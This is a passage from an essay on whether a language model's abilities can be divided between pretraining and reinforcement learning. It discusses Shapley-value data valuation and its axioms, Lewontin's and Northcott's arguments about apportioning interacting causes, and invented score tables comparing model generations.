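The same data can have different effects depending on when in training it is used. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers moved part of a fixed amount of music-related text from post-training to pretraining. This made the model worse at predicting that kind of text immediately after post-training, but after further fine-tuning on chemistry, it kept more of what it had learned about music.

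Interaction is sometimes small. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) describes training four base models on groups of three, six or nine sources of preference data. Changing the order of the sources never made more than twice as much difference as repeating a run. The researchers could also reconstruct a group's effect from models trained on one source each, within the same margin. Similar datasets within a single short stage may therefore have nearly unique shares. This doesn't help much in dividing influence between pretraining and RL, because RL achieves almost nothing without pretraining.

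### What the Shapley value guarantees

For n contributors, the Shapley value of contributor i is

φᵢ = (1 / n!) Σ [v(Sᵢ and i) − v(Sᵢ)]

The sum runs over all n! possible orders, and Sᵢ is the group of contributors that come before i in a given order. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, list four conditions, or axioms, that only this rule satisfies together:

| Axiom | Requirement | Practical benefit |
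|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Credits add up to the total gain | A buyer's payment is fully distributed |
| Symmetry | Contributors that add the same amount to every group get the same credit | Names and reputations don't matter |
| Nullity | A contributor that never changes the score gets nothing | Nobody earns credit for useless data |
| Linearity | Credit for a weighted sum of tests is the same weighted sum of the credits | Tests can be scored separately and combined later |

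These are attractive conditions for sharing money. In the example, they give pretraining the 10 points it produces alone plus half of the 70-point interaction. The equal split follows from the axioms, and no experiment could show that RL caused 35 of those points rather than 50.

The result also depends on what counts as one contributor, even when the finished model is the same. Suppose the developer ran RL in two rounds, and neither round helps without the other. If each round counts as a contributor, the 70 points are split three ways, and pretraining gets 10 + 70/3, or 33.3 points, which lowers its share from 56% to 42%. Now suppose RL counts as one contributor but the human text counts as two, web pages and code, and the model needs both to score anything. The human text then gets 10 + 2 × 70/3, or 56.7 points, which is 71%.

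Another weakness is that the Shapley value depends on the score for RL alone, which comes from a model that nobody would want to build. If that score were 30, pretraining's share would be (10 + 50) / 2 / 80, or 37.5%, even though the finished model scored the same 80. In some fields RL alone does very well, as AlphaZero showed in chess and Go.

Zheng and colleagues point out that if someone copies every dataset and submits the copies as a separate contribution, the Shapley value gives the copies half of the total credit, even if they add nothing to the originals. Synthetic rephrasings of web pages aren't exact copies, but a Shapley calculation would tend to move credit from the original pages to the rephrased ones in the same way. The human share would fall even if the rephrased pages added nothing to what the model learned.

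To avoid this, Zheng and colleagues propose a version of the Shapley value that considers only orders consistent with how the developer built the model. In one of their examples, two people supply identical data for consecutive training stages. The first dataset improves the score by 5 and the second by 1. The ordinary Shapley value gives them 3 each if the second would also have added 5 to the untrained model, while the new rule gives them 5 and 1. In the example with pretraining and RL, the new rule gives pretraining 12.5% and doesn't use the score for RL alone.

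Zheng and colleagues designed their rule for markets in which companies buy and sell data and related services. Payments have to add up to the money available, and it is reasonable to choose a rule that encourages people to supply original data. But causes don't have to add up to a fixed total. If a safe opens only with two keys, it may be fair to split a reward equally between the keyholders, but it doesn't follow that each key caused half of the opening, since the safe would have stayed shut if either key had been missing. Similarly, 12.5% might be a reasonable payment for the pretraining text, but it would poorly describe the text's influence on a model that scores zero without it.

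### Genes, environment and bricks

Biologists have long argued about whether a trait can be divided between genes and environment. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) uses bricklaying to explain the problem. If two men lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. Counting no longer works when one man only prepares mortar for the other, and comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would make no sense. Lewontin concluded that when causes interact, we can't say how much of a single result, such as one person's height, each cause contributed. Using a share of tokens or compute to measure influence makes the same mistake as comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks.

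The division works in some cases in physics. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010), an essay from 1988, begins with a particle that both gravity and electricity accelerate. One law gives the gravitational force and another the electrical force, so a physicist can calculate the two contributions separately and add them. Nothing similar is available for training. In the example, the separate results for pretraining and RL are 10 and 0, which don't add up to 80.

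Many biologists ask about differences within a population instead. The widely accepted view, according to Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, is that it makes no sense to credit genes or environment more in a single case, but that one of them may account for more of the variation in a population. A statistical method called the *analysis of variance* divides that variation into a part for each factor and a part for their interaction. Applied to the four versions of the model, it gives these results:

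| Population of models | Pretraining | RL | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have pretraining, half have RL | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| All have RL, half have pretraining | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Equal numbers of all four versions | 45% | 27% | 27% |

Lewontin objected that such results describe only the population studied. Even when genes account for all the variation in a trait, a simple change in the environment can alter the trait completely. Today's language models are closest to the first row, because their developers all use pretraining. RL could explain most of the differences between them even if none of them could do anything without human text.

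He also rejected the defense that adding up separate effects is a good first approximation. Such an approximation holds only near the point where it is made, and removing all of pretraining moves very far from it. This is also a reason to be cautious about the stage-skipping method in Zhang and colleagues' *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, whose first-order estimates add up by construction.

Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, agrees with Lewontin about the analysis of variance but thinks we can still measure causes in a single case. His definition is

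strength of C = E(C₁, W) − E(C₀, W)

where E is the size of the effect, C₁ is the actual cause, C₀ is a stated alternative, and W is everything else, which stays the same. In his invented example, a genetically modified plant with expensive fertilizer grows to 85 units. It would have reached 55 with average fertilizer, and a normal breed with the expensive fertilizer would have reached 80. Relative to those alternatives, the fertilizer contributed 30 units and the breed 5. Northcott thinks the question seems absurd only because people imagine a plant with no genes or no environment at all, which wouldn't grow.

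Which of two causes has more influence can depend on the changes being compared. In one example, a farmer can increase average height by 7.5 units by improving the mix of fertilizers, or by 2.5 units by improving the mix of breeds, so fertilizer matters more. With a smaller improvement in fertilizer and a larger one in breed, the gains are 3 and 5 units, so breed matters more.

For training, this suggests comparing against smaller changes than removing a whole stage. Suppose that halving the pretraining text lowers the score from 80 to 70, while halving RL lowers it to 60. Relative to these alternatives, RL has twice the strength of pretraining, although removing pretraining entirely would lower the score more than removing RL entirely. Northcott's reply lets us give each cause a number if we state the baseline. It doesn't give a single human share, and he accepts that no way of dividing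 responsibility is standard.

### Questions that still have answers

Even without a single percentage for each stage's influence, developers can still ask what would happen if they removed a stage. In the example, removing pretraining lowers the score by 80 points and removing RL lowers it by 70. Both numbers are correct, and they don't need to add up to 80. The model needs both stages for this task, but these numbers are a poor guide to whether development is moving away from imitation learning. As long as RL can't start from random parameters, removing pretraining will reduce every new model's score to about zero, even if nearly all the improvement since the previous model came from RL.

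A developer with spare chips would rather know what a small change to one training stage would do. For one of Shen and colleagues' smaller chess models, with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Such results can help predict where developers will put more compute, but they apply only near the current mix. Microsoft found, for instance, that adding code at the expense of other sources didn't seem to help models predict graduate-level physics text, but this doesn't show that a model could do without code.

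The most relevant evidence on whether AI development is moving away from imitation learning is what explains the difference between two models, because the question is about change over time. If RL accounts for most of the improvement between generations, developers are relying less on imitation for new abilities, even though each model still needs pretraining. The source of the improvement is sometimes easy to identify. For example, Cursor built Composer 1.5 on the same pretrained model as Composer 1, so its gains of 6 to 9 points on coding benchmarks must have come from post-training.

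Most new generations change both stages, and then the developer needs to test the combinations. Here is another invented example:

| | Old RL | New RL |
|---|---|---|
| Old pretraining | 30 | 60 |
| New pretraining | 40 | 80 |

The new RL adds 30 points to the old base model and 40 points to the new one, so it accounts for 60% to 80% of the 50-point improvement, depending on which change is counted first. The stages still interact, but the range is much narrower than 12.5% to 100%, and the developer could actually train all four models. Publishing the range would be more honest than choosing a point within it.

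This comparison, like a pass@k test, can overstate the contribution of imitation if the new pretraining corpus includes reasoning written by RL-trained models. The developer could check this by pretraining another model on the new corpus with that reasoning replaced by human text, and then repeating the same RL.
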